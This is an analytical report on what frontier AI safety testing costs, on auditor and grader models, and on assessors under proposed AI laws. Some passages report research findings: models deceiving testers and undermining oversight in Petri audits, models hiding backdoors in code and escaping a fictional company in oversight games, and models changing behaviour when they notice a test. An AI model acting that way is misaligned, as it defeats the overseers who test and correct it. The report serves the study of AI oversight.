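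The Coalition's best-known total is the roughly $40,000 that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents under common conditions, spent to test nine models on nine benchmarks. The total covers 21,730 attempts at individual tasks and averages roughly $4,400 per model, or $490 for one model on one benchmark.

Testers repeat runs because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all of eight runs. Repeating every test eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Eight repeats of PaperBench alone would cost more than $75,000 for one agent.

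Even eight repeats may be too few for a safety check. If a model does something dangerous in a tenth of its attempts at a task, a single run would miss the behaviour 90% of the time, and eight runs would all miss it 43% of the time. A tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Why the bills are hard to cut

Researchers have greatly reduced the computing needed to test models on fixed question sets. One group cut the computing for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another cut MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Testers can drop most of the questions because the differences between models often show up in a small share of them.

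The cost of agent tests can be cut only by a much smaller factor. The most useful method the EvalEval Coalition found keeps only tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, which reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The remaining tasks are still long, and their results still vary from run to run. The $320,000 programme would fall to between $91,000 and $160,000, whereas the most expensive HELM run would fall from $10,926 to about $100 or less.

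Tests that involve training models can hardly be made cheaper without testing less. The Well, a benchmark for scientific simulation, requires testers to train each new design on 16 datasets at five settings, for 12 hours each time. That comes to 960 hours on an advanced chip, or about $2,400. Dropping a dataset saves money but leaves that subject untested. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that costs less than half as much because it doesn't run the agent's code, so it cannot show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

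These savings are even less useful to a safety regulator than they look, because the methods preserve the ranking of models, while a regulator wants to know whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing. The agent method is especially risky because it drops the tasks that earlier agents nearly always failed, and a new dangerous ability would probably show up first on those.

More spending does not guarantee a better test. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42%. A law that set a minimum testing budget could therefore reward wasteful spending.

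Sharing results could save outsiders more money. Developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay to run the same test on the same model. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared repository of about 230,000 results, covering nearly 5,800 models and 633 benchmarks. An auditor can use it to avoid paying to test an older model again, but it doesn't help with models nobody has tested yet, or with hacking and biology tests that are too sensitive to publish in full.

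### How small budgets hide ability

Stopping a model early saves a tester money but may make the model look safer than it is. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security firm Irregular, concluded that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI's later *More compute, more capability*, which covers test-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works on a task), extends the finding to other fields.

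AISI raised the limit on its short hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. It then estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

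The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A regulator relying on cheap tests would underestimate both the best models' abilities and the speed of improvement.

The full study shows that this does not hold everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts it learned whether its answers were right. The researchers also used AISI's earlier data from two hacking tests.

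| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
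| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little because testers already give models large budgets there. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. If so, testers should spend the most on hacking tests and could save money on some medical questions.

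McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later gave a different answer. This scoring overstates the results an ordinary user would get. It is better suited to hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

Evaluations with large token budgets cost less than their token counts suggest. According to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a full evaluation takes five runs at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, or at most 26.75 billion tokens in total. At the rates AISI gave for its network test, this would cost up to $22,700 on Claude Opus 4.6 and $320 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, the Opus evaluation would cost about $1,100.

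Longer tasks will cost more. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. Running 100 week-long tasks five times each, with a billion tokens per run, would cost $425,000 at the Opus rate and about $6,000 at the DeepSeek rate.

Testers have some ways to use fewer tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but at a diminishing rate. Past a certain point, several independent sessions brought more improvement per token than one longer session. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Even if that means 20 runs at every task, it uses a twelfth of the tokens in the full evaluation. But the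 paper also found that how new models solve new tasks is hard to predict, so short runs cannot rule out a dangerous ability that appears only late in a long one. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown proposes that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic heavy use.

### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses test results and the prices companies charged for models between April 2024 and November 2025 to estimate how the cost of reaching a given score changed. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on graduate-level science questions and about 12 on competition mathematics. The estimate for software repairs was also about 5, but it was based on only 13 data points, too few to rule out a price rise.

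Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* gives a much wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra text that newer models write while reasoning. Testers pay for that text, so the lower figures are the better guide to a testing bill.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends are possible because better scores require more computing. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, setting a new record costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

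These trends favour followers. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a company that matches the leader's ability six months later can run the same test for between a third and a half of what the leader paid. It loses that advantage if regulators add harder tests each year and apply them to everyone. A check that always tests the limits of the best models will keep getting more expensive, and for now the leaders would pay most of that increase.

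### Compliance estimates for particular laws

The Future Society made the most detailed estimate of the cost of complying with the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, the strictest version under consideration in late 2023. It assumed that a developer would hire five extra people for three months to test a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training operations. It also assumed that documentation and quality management would cost the same for every model.

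| Training operations | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for its next model. It also assumed that every developer would spend €41 million on wages, a figure it derived from OpenAI's spending. A small company that trained a model with 10²⁴ operations would probably employ fewer people. Excluding wages, the €824,000 would be 4.3% of investment rather than 1.34%, so the lower figure is probably an underestimate for the companies that the cost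 would burden most.

The estimate is also for a version of the act that the EU did not adopt. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the final act applies its safety duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code. The estimate predates the long agent tests that now account for much of the computing used in testing.

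Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest models to report to it every quarter. It expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, which Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, works out at 333 hours each. Three trade groups told the department that its estimate was far too low. The head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency put the yearly cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company, though nothing suggests that the rule would have covered hers.

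Rinehart, a critic of such laws at AEI, asked three language models for their own estimates and concluded that official estimates tend to be too low. His results for the Commerce rule do not clearly show this. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, so only Claude's estimate was far from the official figure. He also cites a government review that found large errors in both directions in official paperwork estimates.

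In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used a similar method to estimate that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California state study he used elsewhere, the first year would cost $108,000 to $283,000. These estimates are language models' guesses, which are weak evidence. They also predate changes to the act that may have lowered the cost, which Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

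Less information is available about the cost of other laws. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called that state's bill "very light-touch", which suggests a small cost but gives no figure. Congress does not appear to have published an estimate of what the FRONTIER Act would cost developers.

### Fixed costs and smaller companies

A company's burden is the yearly cost of the checks divided by its yearly revenue. Suppose a full safety programme costs $10 million a year whatever the company's size. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. For the smaller company to bear the same burden as the larger one, its programme would have to cost $20,000 a year, about the price of two PaperBench evaluations.

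The cost of a real safety programme is partly fixed. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), every large developer would need a safety framework and a yearly audit, though an auditor would presumably charge more to examine ten models than one. Testing costs vary more, because they depend on the price of running the model and on what the model can do. In AISI's example, the price was about 70 times higher for Claude Opus 4.6 than for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model that McFadyen and colleagues examined on "The Last Ones", stopped improving at a low level of performance, so testers would have learned little by using more tokens.

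Testing also costs more when a model has more uses. A developer that sells a general assistant may have to test separately whether it helps with hacking, helps with biological weapons, or tends to evade human control. Each danger requires its own test tasks and experts, and testers may have to repeat some of the work when the model gets a new tool. A company with one narrow product could skip many of these tests if the law's requirements depended on uses as well as training computation.

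If $3 million of the $10 million is the same for every company and the other $7 million pays for tests, a smaller company whose model needs only a fifth as much testing would pay $4.4 million. That is still 4.4% of its revenue, or 220 times the larger company's share. Costs that grow with the model reduce the smaller company's disadvantage considerably, but they would remove it only if they shrank in proportion to revenue, and the published prices don't suggest that they do.

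Published estimates of compliance costs are much lower than $10 million. A cost of about $1 million, close to The Future Society's middle figure, would be 1% of the smaller company's revenue. Most companies could afford that unless they were already short of cash. The cost would approach 10% of revenue only if the law also required expensive additions such as repeated human trials, large sets of week-long agent tasks, or evaluators who work inside the company all year.

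For a start-up that has raised money but sells little, it makes more sense to compare the cost of the checks with the training budget than with revenue. The Future Society estimated the investment behind a model like GPT-4 at about €457 million, and a $10 million programme of checks would add roughly 2% to that. A developer that can finance such a model can usually afford the checks. The cost is a heavier burden for companies that train models with a tenth or a twentieth of the computing power, if the law covers them.

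## Checks that need the strongest models

A small developer with enough money can hire testers and rent chips, but it cannot train a frontier model just to run a safety check. If a check works only with such a model, the developer has to use a competitor's. People cannot read all the text that a long test produces, so testers increasingly rely on auditor models, which are AI models that test, question or grade other models or search software for flaws.

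The concern about dependence rests on three premises:

1. Some safety checks give valid results only if the auditor model is at or near the frontier.
2. Few companies have such a model.
3. A law requires developers to carry out those checks.

If this is true, a developer without a frontier model can obey the law only as long as a competitor agrees to provide access to one. A developer that has a frontier model can use its own, but it is then testing the model with that same model or a closely related one.

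### Four jobs for an auditor model

| Job | What the auditor model does | How capable it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Tries to break into a system or get past a model's safeguards | About as capable as the attackers the developer expects |
| Questioner | Puts another model in situations where it might misbehave | Good enough to make the situations convincing |
| Grader | Decides whether another model's answers are dangerous or dishonest | Able to recognise a bad answer, which is sometimes much easier than writing one |
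| Searcher | Reads a program's code for flaws | About as capable as the models that attackers will use on the same code |

A model that questions or grades another model has to keep up with it, but one that attacks software or searches it for flaws has to keep up with criminals, whose tools may be weaker than the frontier. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber ability, a tester using the best of them has about the same skill as a criminal who relies on downloaded models. That is enough to test a program against many of today's attacks. A product that customers will use for years needs a stronger test, because today's frontier abilities will reach criminals within months.

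A weak auditor model can prove that a flaw exists but not that there is none. If it writes an attack that works, anyone can rerun it to confirm the flaw. If it finds nothing, the software may be sound or the model may have missed something. In the Amazon case, weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5, but the old OpenBSD flaw went undetected until Mythos Preview found it.

Whether a developer needs a frontier auditor therefore depends on what the law requires. A developer can start with a modest model if it must look for faults and fix the ones it finds, but to show that its own model is safe, it needs an auditor strong enough that finding no faults is meaningful evidence of safety.

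### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic launched Petri, a free set of automated tests, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A tester writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore, such as a model working at a company that is hiding a fraud. An auditor model then simulates everyone and everything the tested model interacts with, including by sending messages, inventing software tools and making up the results they return. It can also roll the conversation back to try a different approach, or write the first words of the tested model's answer. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of misbehaviour.

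In Petri's first run, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions to test 14 frontier models. The tests drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Petri also works with Bloom, a tool that examines a single behaviour in more detail, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Any developer can download Petri but must supply the two models that act as auditor and judge.

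The auditor probably needs to improve as the models it tests improve. An auditor that makes mistakes, such as inventing a bank record whose figures don't add up, gives a model more signs that it is being tested. A more capable model is more likely to notice these signs, and a model that notices them may change its behaviour. Petri's first run shows that an auditor can find many faults in models of its own time, but nobody knows how many it missed.

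Automated checks can also help a developer find fixes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that designed training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents worked on. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours and produced one-shot methods.

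This suggests that smaller developers could work out a repair on a cheap model before applying it to a larger one. But public benchmarks already measure all ten failures. Auditors also have the harder task of finding failures that nobody has described yet.

### How many expert labels a grader can save

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a model gives unsafe answers, and experts would have to label 1,000 answers to estimate the rate precisely enough. A grader could score 100,000 answers cheaply, but its mistakes would distort the estimate. The tester can correct for them in three steps:

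1. The grader scores all 100,000 answers.
2. Experts and the grader both score a small random sample.
3. The tester measures the average difference between them on the sample and adjusts the grader's overall figure by that amount.

If the grader calls 97% of the answers safe but was 4 points too lenient on the sample, the corrected figure is 93%. The correction is itself an estimate, though, and it is only as precise as the sample allows. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how small the sample can be. However many answers the grader scores, it can reduce the number of expert labels by a factor of at most

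1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts'. They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the grader is no more accurate than the tested model. More exactly, this holds when the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model gives a good answer. The factor is then at most 2, so the regulator still needs 500 expert labels.

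A more accurate grader can save more labels. If it makes a fraction ε of the tested model's errors, the limit rises to 2/ε. A grader with half as many errors could reduce the 1,000 labels to 250, and one with a tenth as many could reduce them to 50.

The theorem compares the error rates of the grader and the tested model, not their general ability. In a safety test, an unsafe answer counts as an error. If a model gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, the grader must disagree with the experts on fewer than 1% of answers to save more than half the labels. Even a frontier model may not be that accurate on a specialised subject such as virology. A tester therefore gains less from having the strongest grader when failures are rarer.

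A high rate of agreement can also mislead. When 95% of a model's answers are safe, a grader that labels every answer safe agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses every unsafe one. A weak grader can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the grader is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and wrong about the other 20. Model A answers the 80 correctly and 10 of the 20, while model B answers the 80 correctly and 15 of the 20. On those 20, the grader marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so it gives A 90 points and B 85, although B answered five more questions correctly.

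In experiments on a general-knowledge exam and a test of chatbots, Dorner and colleagues found that savings usually stayed below a factor of two. With yes-or-no scores, savings exceeded that only when leading models of 2024 graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When a grader gave probabilities instead, savings slightly exceeded the limit on a model about 5% less accurate than the grader. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a tester uses. It does assume that the tester samples answers at random, though cleverer sampling brought only modest further savings.

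These results weaken the dependence argument for graders. The developer of the best model can't buy a more accurate grader, so it needs human experts whatever the law requires. A developer just behind the frontier could use a competitor's model to replace at most about half of the expert labels it needs. If the competitor refused, the developer could pay experts for those labels too, and its results would be just as valid.

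The larger danger is that developers don't correct for their graders' errors at all. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most testers treat a grader's scores as the truth or correct them only roughly. It proposes measuring how often a grader wrongly passes or fails an answer and including those rates in the estimate. A regulator could require developers to report both rates, which any company can measure with a sample of expert labels.

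### When the tested model tries to deceive

A model that hides its behaviour makes an auditor's work harder. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a "guard", which tries to keep control or find the truth, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They gave every model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

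1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard has a 50% chance of success against an equally rated opponent and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers measured general ability separately, using ratings based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. For each game, they fitted lines showing how a model's skill in each role rose with its general ability. They then used these lines to calculate how often a guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability.

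| Game | What happens | Guard's estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One hidden player tries to eliminate five villagers, who vote on whom to expel | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite answers, and the guard has to choose the right one | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, and the guard inspects the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

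The debate figure is not a success, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. A gap of 400 points is also very wide. People comparing the two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times in eleven, and the gap between models released a few months apart is usually much smaller.

The other figures are rough too. In the matches the researchers ran, even the strongest models hid a backdoor from the weakest guards little more than 50% of the time. The 10% estimate comes from the fitted lines. More capable models had an advantage only because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at disguising the ones that did. The Wargames result also depends on the judgment of another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether the Houdini had escaped. Finally, the researchers told the models to play these roles, and a model that had learned to deceive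 might behave differently.

The direction of the results is more credible than the percentages. Guards with greater general ability did better in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, which supports the claim that stronger models make better auditors. In Backdoor Code they did only slightly better, so a stronger auditor would have helped much less.

One proposed remedy for a wide gap is a chain of auditors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so two links that each succeed 80% of the time give a chain that succeeds 64% of the time. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of links for each game.

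Regulators could find out how strong an auditor needs to be by planting known faults in a frontier model and counting how many each auditor model finds. They could then set a minimum score for auditors instead of requiring a particular model or amount of computing power. A small developer could meet that minimum with a cheaper model, a specialised one, or a weaker model helped by experts.

### Easier checks and deeper access

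Checking an output is often easier than producing it. A model needs great skill to write a working attack, but a simple program can confirm that the attack opened a file it should not have reached. A developer can test for many dangerous actions this way, such as deleting records or contacting a forbidden server, without a grader. Dorner and colleagues say their limit of two doesn't hold in such cases, where judging is much easier than the task.

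*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. If AI systems do that research, it may contain systematic errors that both people and other AI systems miss, leaving a developer confident in an unsafe model. A stronger auditor might catch more of these errors, but no simple program can confirm that it has caught them all.

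Deeper access can also make up for a weaker auditor. An auditor with the weights can remove a model's refusals, watch its internal activity, or train it to have a known fault and see whether a test catches that fault. Access helps most in finding out what a model could do without its safeguards, but it helps less in checking a program the model wrote for a backdoor, because the auditor can already read the whole program.

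An evaluator can get such access only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that from August 2 the Commission can request access to the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. A small developer testing its own model already has the weights, so it can use this access whether or not a competitor lends it an auditor.

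### Renting a competitor's model

A company can use a frontier model as an auditor without owning one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to many of their best models, and small developers can buy it. They can also use open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw. In July, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models to roughly match the frontier models of that time within 9 to 12 months. It added that existing models can produce comparable results when skilled security experts use them, although its source for this was a blog post by a company, AISLE.

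If ENISA is right, a developer that can't rent the best auditor model has to wait and pay more for experts, which is a much smaller problem than permanent exclusion. But a developer that has to finish its checks before releasing a model can't wait a year for a better auditor. Served access also has several weaknesses.

Auditing often looks like misuse, because a questioner has to write manipulative messages and an attacker has to write working attacks. The supplier's filters may block both, as they often block legitimate cyber defence. A verified account may remove the filters, but to get one the developer has to apply to a competitor for approval and disclose what it plans to test.

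Suppliers' usage limits can make a large test impractical. A full evaluation of hacking ability can produce up to 26.75 billion tokens. At a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, an auditor model would need more than nine days to read them all. A supplier may also mistake thousands of similar requests in a short time for distillation and close the account.

A supplier's terms can forbid customers from using its model's answers to develop a competing model. An auditor can still report a fault under such terms, but training the developer's model on the auditor's transcripts to fix the fault could violate the terms, because it also improves a competing product. A supplier can also stop serving a company it sees as a rival, as OpenAI decided to do with Cursor.

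The strongest models may not be for sale, and a government can cut off foreign users, as happened with Mythos 5 in June. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that European governments had worried for months about access to the most advanced models. The European Commission complains that suppliers often don't explain how they choose who gets access. By the end of 2026, it plans to publish guidance on access for European organisations, including what to do if a supplier or a foreign government withdraws a model. The guidance will put no new obligations on suppliers. Bertuzzi (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations, with Brussels relying on negotiated access to American models.

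Because of these weaknesses, a law that required developers to use a frontier auditor would also need to require someone to supply one, on terms that allowed attacks, high-volume use and repairs based on the results. Without this duty to share, the leading developers could decide which of their competitors were able to comply.

### Testing a model with itself

A developer that uses its own frontier model as the auditor avoids these problems, but that auditor is less independent. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that language models rate their own answers more favourably than those of other models. A model may also miss a fault because it learned the same mistake. For example, if a developer's training data contains a wrong claim about which laboratory procedures are harmless, the tested model may repeat the claim and a grader trained on the same data may accept it.

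Suppose two graders each miss 10% of dangerous answers. If they make their mistakes independently, only 1% of the dangerous answers get past both. If they miss the same answers, 10% still get through. Using models from different developers therefore helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Distillation can reduce that difference, because a model trained on Claude's answers may have learned some of Claude's mistakes.

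It is hard to tell how much of this problem comes from using one developer's models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), every agent and judge came from one model family. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the faults of AI judges in general from those of that family. It adds that other studies found biases in the same direction across different families, which suggests that switching suppliers removes only some of the errors. The study also shows how easily the problem spreads, because human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code samples and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39.

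The developer of the best model therefore can't find a stronger model to use as an auditor, and the closest substitute may be its own model. A developer with a weaker model can find a stronger and more independent auditor, but a competitor controls it. If it gets access, it may end up with a better check than the leader has.

### Whether any law requires a frontier auditor

The frontier AI laws leave the choice of tools largely open and do not appear to require any particular auditor model. The European Commission says the European code of practice requires developers to use "adequately qualified" outside evaluators as well as their own staff, and it plans to propose criteria for those evaluators. The Commission could decide that an evaluator without access to a strong auditor model is not qualified, but its plan does not include such a requirement.

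A requirement might also come from general security law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, from operating systems to baby monitors. Most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027, but the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting has applied since September 11, 2026. Four phrases in the European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act* bear on whether the Act creates such a requirement.

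| Words in the act | What they require | What a frontier-scanning duty would need |
|---|---|---|
| "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" | A product must not go on sale with a known flaw that attackers can use | An authority would have to count flaws that a frontier model could find as already known |
| "effective and regular tests and reviews" | The maker must keep testing the product's security, by a method it chooses | An authority or court would have to find tests without a frontier model ineffective |
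| "state of the art mechanisms" | The maker must protect data, for example by encrypting it | A broader text, since this phrase doesn't cover the search for flaws |
| "generally acknowledged state of the art" | An outside body that has approved a product must watch for advances that put its approval in doubt | Frontier scanning would have to become generally accepted practice |

The act therefore contains no duty to scan with a frontier model, and its best-known phrase about the state of the art concerns protecting data. The words "generally acknowledged" also weaken the argument that the act requires a model that only a few hundred organisations may use. That argument would be stronger if every large software company scanned its code with AI and the tools were on general sale.

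The duty about known flaws could discourage makers from scanning their products, because they have to deal with any flaws they find. The duty to run effective tests works against this, but it leaves makers some choice about how thoroughly to test. When someone else with a frontier model finds a flaw in a widely used component and publishes it, the flaw becomes known for every product that contains the component, including those whose makers have no AI tools.

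Tools based on frontier AI may find large numbers of vulnerabilities. One company told ENISA that it recorded about 80 officially numbered vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. After it began using such tools, it recorded about 500 a day. ENISA concludes that companies should move resources from finding flaws to deciding which to fix first, but it reports that smaller companies may need access to the latest models.

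European officials have so far encouraged AI scanning without requiring it. The Commission's plan recommends that organisations start using available AI, including open-source models, to find vulnerabilities. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that no new legislation accompanies the plan. In July the Commission also published non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, though Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the authorities that supervise products are expected to consult the guidance.

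According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), under the guidance a maker that discovers an exploitable flaw shortly before a release may weigh the danger against the reasons for a short delay in fixing it. Cost and commercial strategy alone do not justify leaving the flaw in place. This rule applies once somebody has found a flaw, and it doesn't specify which tools the maker should use to search for flaws.

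Liability could bring these recommendations closer to a duty. For products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, the EU's revised rules can make a manufacturer liable for a defect that exists because it did not supply a security update it could have supplied. Freshfields explains that liability still depends on the safety people are entitled to expect. As more companies scan their products with AI, courts may decide that people are entitled to expect products free of the flaws such scans routinely find.

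Suppose thieves use a flaw in a baby monitor to watch a family's home, and a cheap scanner that anyone can buy would have found the flaw. The maker would struggle to argue that it could not have supplied an update. That argument would be much stronger if only Mythos 5 could have found the flaw and Anthropic had refused the maker access, though no court appears to have decided the point.

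## Who performs the checks and who pays

Even a developer that has the money and the auditor models for a safety check needs someone to run it and judge the result. It can use its own staff, hire an auditor, or answer to an assessor that the government licenses or employs. The choice affects how much outsiders can trust the result and how long a small developer may have to wait for it.

### Four kinds of assessor

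Developers still do most of the testing they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally. The other 166 or so, roughly two per system card, involved outsiders, and the same few organisations recur across developers. Some of these organisations received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The count covers only what the parties disclosed and doesn't show how long the outside tests took.

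A developer's own staff can watch a model throughout training and see trade secrets without the clearance an outsider would need. But they work for a company that loses sales if a release is late, and its managers decide which results to publish.

The table compares self-testing with three alternatives. The entries for hired auditors and licensed bodies come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925. The entry for a government institute is based on the description of a rival bill, the American AI Security Act, in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

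| Assessor | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can see | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | Whatever managers allow | Only if managers agree |
| A hired auditor | The developer | The developer | Records, staff and systems that the audit reasonably needs | No |
| A licensed private body | The developer, from those the Commerce Department has licensed | The developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request | No, but it must report an imminent catastrophe to the Commerce Secretary, who can |
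| A government institute | Congress | The public, unless the law sets a fee | The model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release | Generally yes, unless it misses its deadline |

### Auditors and verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act

The bill would require each large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking. It would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

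A developer could pass this audit by faithfully following a weak framework. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, similarly objects that an audit OpenAI proposed in June would not test whether a developer's public reports were complete. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem of weak frameworks by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for them. It also adds another assessor for the developers with the highest revenue and spending.

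This assessor, an independent verification organization (IVO), would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance that the model helps someone start an epidemic. Honest assessors could disagree about that, and the bill leaves much of the method to them.

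To get a licence, an applicant would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests, how it would check that a developer had corrected a fault, and how its methods would keep up with new models. The plan would also name any subcontractors and give its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Regulations due within 180 days of enactment would require IVOs to report their funding and revenue and to examine their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

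The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or failed to keep up with the technology. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This exception would give an IVO a strong reason to report problems, but also a reason to protect itself by making a long list of recommendations.

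An IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was enough. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The IVO would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk, and only the Secretary could then suspend the model.

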